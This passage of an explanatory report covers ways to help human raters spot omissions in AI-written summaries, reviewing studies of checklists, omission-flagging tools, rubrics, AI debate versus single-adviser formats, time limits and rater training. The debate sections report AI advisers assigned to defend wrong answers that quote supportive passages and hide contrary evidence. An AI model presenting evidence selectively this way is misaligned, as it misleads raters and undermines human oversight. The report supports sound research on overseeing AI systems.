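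The check flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The single-prompt check instead uses one model, prompted to list the transcript's facts, look for each in the note and score the note out of 10. The model can reason before it answers. This check flags a note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | d′, from the two rates |
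|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, eight yes-or-no answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Multi-step check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Single-prompt check | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

Both checks were much better than the open question at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. The two checks had about the same d′, and differed mainly in that the single-prompt check flagged notes more readily. Both still missed most omissions. Even among omissions graded critical, the multi-step check caught only 40% and the single-prompt check 59%.

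The content of a flag may matter more to a human rater than the rates. The multi-step check lists the missing fact, its severity and the transcript line behind it, so she can confirm the omission in a minute, whereas the single-prompt check returns only a low score and she has to reread everything. One run of the single prompt costs about 5 cents, and the multi-step check costs about 45 cents a note.

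Most of the gain came from having the judge answer each item separately. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when the judge marked every fact as present or absent. The study didn't test whether people behave similarly, but if they do, a form that raters have to fill in will help them more than a list beside the screen.

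Averaging the answers also removes most of their value. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with omissions contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. In a test on part of the benchmark, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of those with omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same answers and with the same false-alarm rate. A longer summary that a company reports as "93% complete" could still be missing a line on side effects.

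### Restated facts and real notes

Neither check works when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears in full somewhere else. Of the 57 notes like this, the multi-step check flagged none and the single-prompt check flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there, because the remaining mention is usually under a different heading.

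The severity grades keep false alarms low. When the multi-step check also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, it caught 59% of omissions but flagged 36% of clean notes. A cruder version with about 62 unaudited facts per consultation flagged nearly every clean note, since no note contains them all. But the grades are debatable. Without seeing the AI's grades, a physician on the team rated only one of ten facts that had triggered flags as critical. After a second look with more context, the physician rated six as critical, though all ten mattered clinically. Raters who keep finding that "critical" flags are not critical may stop taking them seriously.

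False alarms rose sharply on 261 real notes from three commercial products. The multi-step check flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single-prompt check flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of the others. From lists of similar length, the multi-step check judged an average of 2.0 facts missing per real note and 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of these false alarms are probably omissions that the people and models verifying the notes missed or considered too minor.

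The single-prompt check distinguished real notes with omissions from the others about as well as before (d′ = 1.19), but its threshold was wrong for them. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The multi-step check distinguished the real notes less well than before, with d′ falling to 0.80, and Fox and colleagues did not reset its threshold. Anyone who adopts such a check should set the threshold on their own outputs, after people have read a sample of them.

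Fox and colleagues also found that scoring notes by how many listed facts they contain is a poor way to find false statements. Paired discrimination for added or altered content was 0.66 with this score, compared with 0.94 for the best open-question judge, so it makes sense to keep a separate check for explicit errors.

### Gaps in the list itself

If the migraine list has no item on side effects, every summary that leaves them out will pass. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the answer-key study mentioned earlier, suggests that AI models often write incomplete lists and rarely notice the gaps.

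In one study's main review experiment, the answer key for each question was a list of words that can have a given meaning. The researchers added two wrong words to a key or deleted two right ones, then asked a model which words to remove or add. Two smaller models caught most of the wrong words but at most 15% of the deletions. A larger model recovered 37.5% of the deleted words, but mostly by adding words freely. It also proposed adding between five and six words, on average, to keys that had nothing missing.

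The paper explains that a reviewer can test a wrong word by asking whether it belongs, but to test for a missing word, the reviewer must first think of it, which the key's author failed to do. This difficulty applies to people as well as models, though not necessarily to the same degree.

Word meanings are fuzzy, so the researchers repeated the test with lists of 15 words and rules that anyone can apply, such as "contains a double letter". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (2025) caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the deletions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct keys and additions to 54% of them. Its catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 points for wrong words but by only nine points for deletions, a difference that could be chance.

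When a model drafts the list and a person or another model reviews it, the reviewer will tend to delete bad items and overlook missing ones, so each round of review can make the list narrower. Having two people write separate lists and merging them would avoid this, because each can supply what the other forgot.

The study also points to two ways of getting better lists from a model. The first is to let the model reason before answering. This nearly closed the gap on the simple rules, raising the score of GPT-5.1's lists from 0.67 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect list. The second is to have the model write a rule instead of a list. Small models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed the matching words, but 0.98 or more when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it. For the migraine trial, a rule might be "include any harm that made more than 5% of patients stop",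 which a model could then apply to each sentence of the report.

No such rule covers everything a patient needs to know, but it is easier to list what an output should contain from a source than from memory. Fox and colleagues used a model to extract facts from transcripts, and it found almost every fact that people had listed.

### Three clinicians with and without a tool

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether showing people which items are missing helps them. Their tool treats every sentence of the source as a possible item. A language model scores each sentence five times for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. The tool then highlights the sentences that look important but do not seem to be covered. It also flags statements in the summary that the source does not seem to support.

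Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital stays. They saw the tool's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, and had no help in the other 38. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The list of omissions that counted as real came from a stronger AI model.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
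|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the tool flagged | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions highlighted, flagged or both | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result is a rise in detected omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this includes omissions that the tool flagged even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The remaining 19 points are omissions that the tool flagged and the clinician did not highlight. Clinicians may have seen no need to mark them again, or they may have disagreed with the flags or not looked at them. The study did not record whether they accepted each flag.

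The figures show no sign that the flags stopped clinicians from looking elsewhere, whereas ChatGPT's reviews seemed to have that effect in the study by Tufano and colleagues. The tool missed 43.3% of the omissions. Clinicians using it found about half of those, similar to the half of all omissions that unaided clinicians found. This comparison assumes that the omissions the tool missed were no easier for people to find than the rest.

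The three clinicians also differed widely. With the tool, the share of omissions they found in their own reviews rose from 70% to 71% for one, from 63% to 76% for another, and from 20% to 33% for the third. The clinician who did best without the tool barely improved, but three people are too few to tell whether such tools mainly help weaker reviewers.

Two further results make the benefit less certain. By the AI's labels, only 17.7% of the tool's omission flags and 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights pointed to real omissions. The tool also showed about 25 flags per review. Either the clinicians marked a great deal that didn't matter, or their standard for an omission differed from the one behind the AI's labels. A false-alarm rate on clean copies would have been more informative, but the study didn't include any.

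The edited summaries were also no better with the tool. In the 70 that a model relabelled, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch and so relying less on the annotations. Bedi and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it used flags from an earlier version of the tool.

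### How much of the source remains to be read

A tool that highlights every sentence never misses an omission, so a tool's detection rate means little unless we also know how much the rater still has to read. Bedi and colleagues let the user set a limit on missed omissions, then choose the thresholds that stay within that limit and produce the fewest highlights.

They required the tool to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unhighlighted, on average across documents. To set the thresholds, they tried increasingly strict settings on documents with labelled omissions and stopped when they could no longer be 95% confident of staying within that limit. This takes at least 19 labelled documents. Even if the tool missed nothing on 18 documents, the test could not rule out chance, because 0.85^18 is 0.054, which is above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows, while 0.85^19 is 0.046.

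The method kept misses below the limit on all five collections of documents, but the reading it left varied widely:

| Documents | Source sentences, on average | Share highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 62% |
| Sets of notes for discharge summaries | 359 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% |

For a discharge summary, the rater would have to look at about 236 sentences, so many that she might as well read the whole record. Because the limit applies to the average share of omissions, the tool still missed at least one omission in most of the long documents.

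Hiding sentences that fall below a threshold for importance, or that the summary seems to cover, reduces the load. The thresholds for importance and coverage have to be set together because both remove sentences. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then hid the sentences that seemed covered, without recalibrating, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

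Whether the tool stays within the 15% limit also depends on who labels the omissions. On a small sample of conversations, it missed 6.7% of the omissions labeled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labeled by another.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with CARE, instead limits the reading by ranking the items. The researchers took 5,000 hospital admissions for which clinicians had written summaries and had a model label which sentences in the patients' records the summaries reflected. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels for new admissions. For an AI-written summary, the tool takes the 100 sentences that the smaller model predicts a clinician would most likely have included, and a language model checks which of them the summary lacks.

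Two board-certified clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries from both the tool and a rival system, in which a language model scored the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had proposed which candidate.

| | Trained on past summaries | Language model scores importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician (of 250) | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
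| Candidates confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |

Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. A rater can review ten candidates, more than half of them worth further thought, much more easily than 236 highlighted sentences.

But these figures measure how many candidates were good, not how many omissions the tool found. The top 100 sentences included only about 52% of those reflected in the clinicians' summaries, and the tool never checked the rest. Medical records repeat facts, so the tool may have missed a smaller share of distinct facts. To find out, clinicians would have had to read entire records, about 580 sentences each.

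The clinicians may also have confirmed too many candidates. Every candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its background, and the study included no decoys to measure how often the clinicians would confirm a sentence that the summary already covered. Both systems had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the 56% figure.

A tool that learns from past summaries which items to check will give low priority to items that those summaries often omit. If it had trained on the emergency physicians' unassisted notes in the study by Song and colleagues, it would give a low rank to the item that most of the notes left out, whether or not that item mattered. Experts in the field should therefore be able to add items, such as allergies, that the tool must always check.

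### Answers without a source

When someone asks a chatbot what helps against migraine, the list of items the answer should contain has to come from what people know about the subject, because there is no trial report to extract it from.

A checklist for a whole domain takes the least work, because the same list can be used for thousands of answers. For any answer that recommends a treatment, it might cover how much the treatment helps, its common harms, who should not take it, the alternatives and when to see a doctor. Such a list would prompt a rater to look for side effects, but it would not include facts about a particular drug, such as that it does nothing for people over 65.

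An expert can write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for the specific question. The rubric could include the result for older patients, if the expert knows about it. Writing a rubric for every question takes an expert's time, which makes sense for a fixed set of test questions that a developer reuses, but not for ordinary ratings.

Raters can also write down what a good answer should contain before they read the output. This takes a few minutes and keeps the output from setting their expectations. But a rater who has never heard that migraine drugs can cause dizziness won't put it on her list, so this method suits raters who know the field.

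Once the items are written, checking them is fairly reliable. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), seven people judged whether simulated conversations had met 600 checklist items, and an AI judge agreed with the majority on 93% of them. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and an AI judge agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. Neither figure measures whether the lists were complete, since two raters can agree on every item of a checklist that omits side effects.

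*RubricBench* (2026) shows how much a rubric's usefulness depends on its items. On 100 comparisons between two outputs, an AI judge picked the better one 83% of the time with rubrics written by people and 54% of the time, barely above chance, with rubrics written by a model. Two experienced human annotators also struggled with the model's rubrics. In one example, the rubric rewarded following the user's instructions exactly and neglected safety, so an answer that violated the rules passed. Every comparison used a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether people do better with a good rubric than with none. It also did not count omissions separately.

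Rubrics can also include unnecessary requirements. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports this problem in tests that language models wrote for computer programs. The tests wrongly rejected 58–92% of correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements. When the researchers discarded every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct, wrong rejections fell to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. A company can check a checklist the same way, by first trying it on answers that experts consider complete. If a good answer about migraine fails an item, the item is probably unnecessary or badly worded.

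A rater who has ticked every box may assume that the output is complete. The form should therefore end by asking whether anything else is missing, with a space to name the missing fact. Raters' answers can become items in the next version of the list.

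## Showing raters the case for the opposite answer

An adviser assigned to find what a summary leaves out could also help a rater. Suppose one AI adviser argues that the migraine drug works for patients in general, citing the 40% fall in attacks among those aged 65 and under. A second adviser has the same trial report and is told to argue the opposite. Its best move is to quote the line the first adviser left out: "Patients over 65 got no benefit."

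As with a search for contrary passages, the advisers have to argue about what a reader would conclude from the summary, such as "The drug works for migraine patients in general," rather than whether the 40% figure is right.

### Two arguments, a debate or a single adviser

Researchers have compared three formats:

- **Two arguments side by side.** The rater reads one argument for each answer, and neither argument responds to the other.
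- **Debate.** Two advisers argue for opposite answers over several turns and can attack each other's claims. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their raters. They hoped that telling a lie would prove harder than refuting one.
- **A single adviser.** One adviser argues for one answer, and the rater can usually ask it questions. Researchers call this consultancy and use it as the baseline. In most experiments, they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

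### Stories the rater cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested debate with people in every role. Nineteen participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and raters. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had two possible answers. The advisers could read the story, but the rater saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine. The team also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the adviser.

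In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and the rater saw the most persuasive one. The 21 raters made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| Raters' accuracy | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 74% | 84% |
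| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, raters with no adviser got 60% of answers right. Debate brought no improvement with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that raters could often tell they were wrong.

Both teams reviewed every session that ended in a wrong answer and recorded the causes. With a single adviser, the main cause was the rater's failure to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. This contributed to 74% of the errors examined by Khan and colleagues and 52% of those examined by Michael and colleagues. The advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When no contrary passage turned up, the rater could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding one.

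In a debate, a claim is more likely to be true if an opponent who has read the story leaves it unchallenged. But opponents also miss things. The adviser arguing for the right answer had failed to use the best evidence in 67% of the debate errors in the later experiment and 46% in the earlier one.

Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives a rough measure of how often missing evidence contributed to a wrong answer. In the later experiment, it did so in about 16% of single-adviser sessions and 8% of debates. In the earlier one, the figures were about 14% and 7%. Adding an opponent seems to have halved how often this happened. But the researchers assigned the causes afterwards, and the earlier figures are based on only about 25 errors in each format.

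### Stories the rater can read

Two earlier experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. They saw the story alone, with quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, or with both quotations and arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

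The arguments may have failed because nobody had answered them, so the same group added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They gave 16 selected raters up to five minutes per judgment. Raters who had only the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Raters who also had the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the scoring rewarded raters for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without the arguments and counter-arguments.

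Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for their better result: their debates had no fixed length, raters could question the advisers, and raters could not open the story. The experiment by Khan and colleagues counts against the first two. Its debates had a fixed three rounds, and raters who could ask questions did no better than those who only read the transcript. The most likely explanation is therefore that raters could not open the story. Without the source, raters depend on the advisers for every fact, so they can benefit even from arguments that would add nothing to their own reading of it.

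Debate also did not beat reading the source. People with the full story and no time limit answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, about the same as the 88% with debate. These results support using debate when the source is too long to read or the rater doesn't have it, but not as a replacement for a trial report that she could read in ten minutes.

Quotations may help judges more than arguments do. When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because free text helped the side with the wrong answer. Hearing both sides may also matter more than having them respond to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an AI judge got 73.5% of easier questions right with a single adviser, 82.2% with two separate advisers and 82.5%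 with a debate. On harder questions, it scored 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Arguments for both verdicts did not help in the DeepMind experiment described earlier, where human raters could search the web.

### Claims people already have opinions about

Raters who judge a chatbot's answer without a source often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, before and after a session of about 11 minutes with one or two GPT-4o advisers.

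Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The difference came mainly from people with mainstream views. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved in both formats, and debate's advantage among them could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They hid no text from the raters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser. The rise after debate is unlikely to be chance. But the debate group started lower, and the percentages imply only about 90 people in one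 group and 80 in the other, so the gap between their final scores could be chance.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. A format that helps a company's AI judges may not help its human raters, and vice versa.

### When the adviser is usually right

The single advisers in these experiments were wrong half the time because researchers had told them to be. Models in ordinary use are right more often, so the baseline flatters debate. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues show by how much. Their raters were right in 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. With an adviser that is right with probability p, their accuracy would be

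0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

This matches the 70.1% from debate when p is about 0.7. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the same raters would score about 79%, well above debate, and would still end up with the wrong answer in most of the cases where the adviser was wrong. (The calculation assumes that a model making an honest mistake is as persuasive as one told to defend a wrong answer.)

*Confirmation bias* describes two studies with a more realistic adviser, whose answers were right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that the adviser was usually but not always right.

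In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. The model's original answer was right on three of the four questions each person answered.

People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's accuracy of 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. These questions made up only a quarter of the total, so even a 16-point gain on them would raise overall accuracy by only four points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative but worth testing in another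 experiment.

The arguments also made people trust the model less. On average, someone who began 50% sure of the model's answer would have ended up about 83% sure without the arguments and 74% sure with them. The study found no clear sign that trust fell more when the model was wrong. People who saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they had become more doubtful of a model that was usually right.

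In all, participants overcame a wrong original answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Study 2 in *Confirmation bias* shows what can happen when people don't see opposing arguments. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. Participants stated their confidence before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, after reading them, and again after searching the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research.

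People were more confident in the AI's answer after searching than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that finding support for even a minor claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion. This would be a serious problem when an answer presents evidence selectively, because every figure a rater looks up will be correct.

Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. Another ten people who never saw the AI's answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen it.

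Pay made little visible difference. In Study 1, half the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten points more accurate. Knowing this had no measurable effect, and nobody earned the bonus. In Study 2, the first 67 people received a flat $17.50 per question, and those with research questions did slightly worse than those without. The next 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and the gap disappeared. But the instructions had also changed, and the second group was small. Even with the bonus, people became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

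The same paper reanalyses a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that would help less as models come to know everything their raters know. Harder questions could also have led to longer chats, and on reading-comprehension questions length made no difference.

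### Omissions that survive two advisers

These experiments all measured how often people picked the right answer, and none scored omissions directly. Two of the teams also recorded the causes of errors, which is the closest any of the experiments came to measuring missing evidence.

Two advisers can also leave out the same fact. If they argue about whether the migraine drug works at all ages, one will cite the 30% average and the other the result for older patients. Mentioning that one patient in eight stopped taking the drug would help neither argument. A rater could follow the whole debate and still approve a summary that omits the side effects. If both advisers are copies of one model working from the same search results, they will probably also miss some of the same things.

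Michael and colleagues compare debate with court trials in which each side's lawyer presents the evidence that helps their client. In other legal systems, a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. A checklist written from the whole clinical trial report is closer to the magistrate's method, because it includes side effects whether or not they help either side's case.

Like a critic model, a second adviser can raise omissions that don't matter to the reader, and the rater has to filter them out. Raters also sometimes overlook important points. This inattention contributed to 38% of the debate errors in the experiment by Michael and colleagues and 25% in the one by Khan and colleagues.

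An adviser that must always object can make a sound summary look doubtful. In the debate experiments, one side was always wrong, so the other side always had something to expose. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 summaries are misleading, and that raters who see a case for and against each summary judge 88% correctly. They would catch 44 of the misleading summaries and reject 114 sound ones. Raters who knew that most summaries were sound would reject fewer, but would probably also catch fewer misleading ones.

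One remedy is to let the second adviser agree with the first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could either support it or object. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when they heard only the proposer, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

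In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often once a critic had commented. Further rounds of reply after the critic's first comment made no measurable difference in any pairing. If that holds for people, a company could skip the debate, ask the second adviser for the most important fact the summary leaves out, and accept "nothing important" as an answer.

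## Giving raters more time and training

Companies can also help raters without adding an AI aid, by giving them more time with each output or by training them. Both raise costs, because a rating that takes twice as long costs about twice as much, and raters produce no ratings while they are being trained.

Giving raters "more time" can mean a longer limit, pay that rewards thoroughness, or extra minutes for a specific task such as filling in a checklist, and these can have different effects. A rater with ten extra minutes to check the summary "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug" might read the trial report to the end and find side effects that the summary omits, or she might just check the 30% again.

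### The same questions with and without a time limit

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is the reading test that supplied the stories for several debate experiments. Writers composed multiple-choice questions about texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, and two groups of online workers answered them. The timed workers read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. The untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes reading the whole text and answering its 20 questions.

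On half of the questions in the finished test, most of the timed workers were wrong. New readers without a time limit later answered a sample of 367 questions, with three readers per question. Their majority vote was right on 93.5% of the sample, and on 89.1% of the questions that most timed workers had gotten wrong.

The contrast between timed and untimed workers exaggerates the value of time. Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that timed workers got wrong and untimed workers got right, and they dropped questions on which the untimed workers did not agree. Untimed workers could also earn 50 cents for a correct answer, while timed workers earned 20. Timed workers had 40 seconds, enough to read about 160 words at an ordinary speed, so they could not have read the whole text. The result is a good reason to give raters enough time to read the source, but it doesn't show what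 a rater gains from fifteen minutes instead of ten.

Both groups also had a question to guide them. A rater checking the migraine summary for omissions has a question such as "How many patients stopped taking the drug?" only if somebody has written a checklist.

### Working against a clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied milder time pressure. People solved logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation before deciding, while others decided first and could then change their answer. On-screen timers suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer.

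In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. People without AI help took 41 seconds per puzzle with timers and 63 seconds without them, but scored about the same (59% and 58%), so extra time does not always help. The timers had no clear effect on how often people followed bad recommendations, but the design may have hidden an effect, because people who had worked against a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared.

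In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with timers throughout or without any. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation first, those with timers adopted more of its wrong and second-best suggestions than those without. They also adopted more of these suggestions than people with timers who had decided for themselves first. Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups with AI help, because following an AI that is usually right is a reasonable way to save time.

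Other studies found similar results, with exceptions. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes two experiments with online workers. According to Swaroop and colleagues, it found that people with more time were less anchored to an AI's answer and relied more on their own knowledge. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

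None of these tasks involved judging a model's writing. Still, a company can easily remove countdown timers. If it has to keep them, raters should record a judgment before they see an aid. A company comparing two time limits should give each rater only one, because otherwise the habit of hurrying will carry over.

### Thirty minutes instead of ten

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to rating. They asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's plan for dealing with water it had polluted, in return for dropping lawsuits. Participants received seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read them and write an essay defending their decision.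 Some had a chatbot throughout, some only for the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

Afterwards, participants judged each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and marked eight statements about the documents right or wrong.

| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments about documents correct, no chatbot | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Trustworthiness correct, no chatbot | 35.3% | 44.3% |
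| Trustworthiness correct, chatbot throughout | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Statements judged correctly, no chatbot | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| Statements judged correctly, chatbot throughout | 50.3% | 59.4% |

More time improved people's judgments of the documents and the statements. But people who had a chatbot for the full 30 minutes were about ten points worse at judging trustworthiness than people without one. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people with the chatbot relied on it and paid less attention to where the information came from, though they advise caution because the effect was modest.

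The essays are more relevant to selective evidence. Zhi and colleagues counted each essay's valid arguments and the difference between the numbers for and against the company's plan. Subtracting this difference from the total and halving the result gives the number of arguments on the side the writer used less, assuming every argument was either for or against. Without a chatbot, people made 3.03 valid arguments in 10 minutes and 5.12 in 30, but the number on the less-used side rose only from 0.27 to 0.36. Almost all the additional arguments were for the side people already favoured.

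People who worked alone for 20 minutes and then had the chatbot for ten made about as many arguments, 5.25 on average, but 0.92 of those were for the side they argued less. Some added points for the other side during the last ten minutes. Raters may likewise gain more from a late prompt to look for contrary evidence than from spending the same time reading further. This is only an analogy, since the participants were defending a decision and may have noticed contrary evidence without writing it down.

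### Whether time alone reveals omissions

No published experiment appears to have given raters different time limits for the same outputs and counted the omissions they found. The RLHF experiment in the next section had limits of three and ten minutes, but for different tasks. More time alone may not be enough. Without help, the raters in the study by Saunders and colleagues missed most of the planted flaws in misleading summaries, even though they had no time limit. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* became more confident in wrong answers after about 20 minutes of research.

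Paying for accuracy made little visible difference in *Confirmation bias*, and a bonus did not reduce how often raters followed wrong AI verdicts in the study by Jain and colleagues. Pay could still matter in ordinary work, where a rater who earns a fixed sum per output earns less per hour by reading the whole source. None of these experiments compared payment per output with payment per hour.

Deciding how raters should spend their time may help more. *LongEval* (2023) recommends that raters judge a long summary clause by clause instead of giving it one overall score. This reduced the standard deviation between raters' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Judging only half the clauses gave nearly the same ranking as judging all of them (a Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). A developer that only wants to know which of its models makes fewer false statements could therefore have raters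 check half the clauses and use the time saved to read the source for omissions.

Nobody has tested that exchange, and the clause-by-clause method doesn't by itself help raters find omissions, because the clauses come from the summary. *LongEval* also measured agreement between raters, which can be high even when they all miss the same false statement.

A company could measure the effect of extra time by giving the flawed and clean migraine summaries to three groups of raters. The first would have five minutes, the second fifteen, and the third fifteen minutes and a checklist to complete. If only the third group found more omissions, the improvement would be due to the checklist.

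### Teaching people that AI makes mistakes

The simplest way to train raters is to warn them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text made students reject more of the correct recommendations.

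Telling people to be sceptical has also backfired. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI whose quality declined during the experiment. Telling participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Longer courses do not fully protect people from being misled by AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because all of the doctors had taken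 the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

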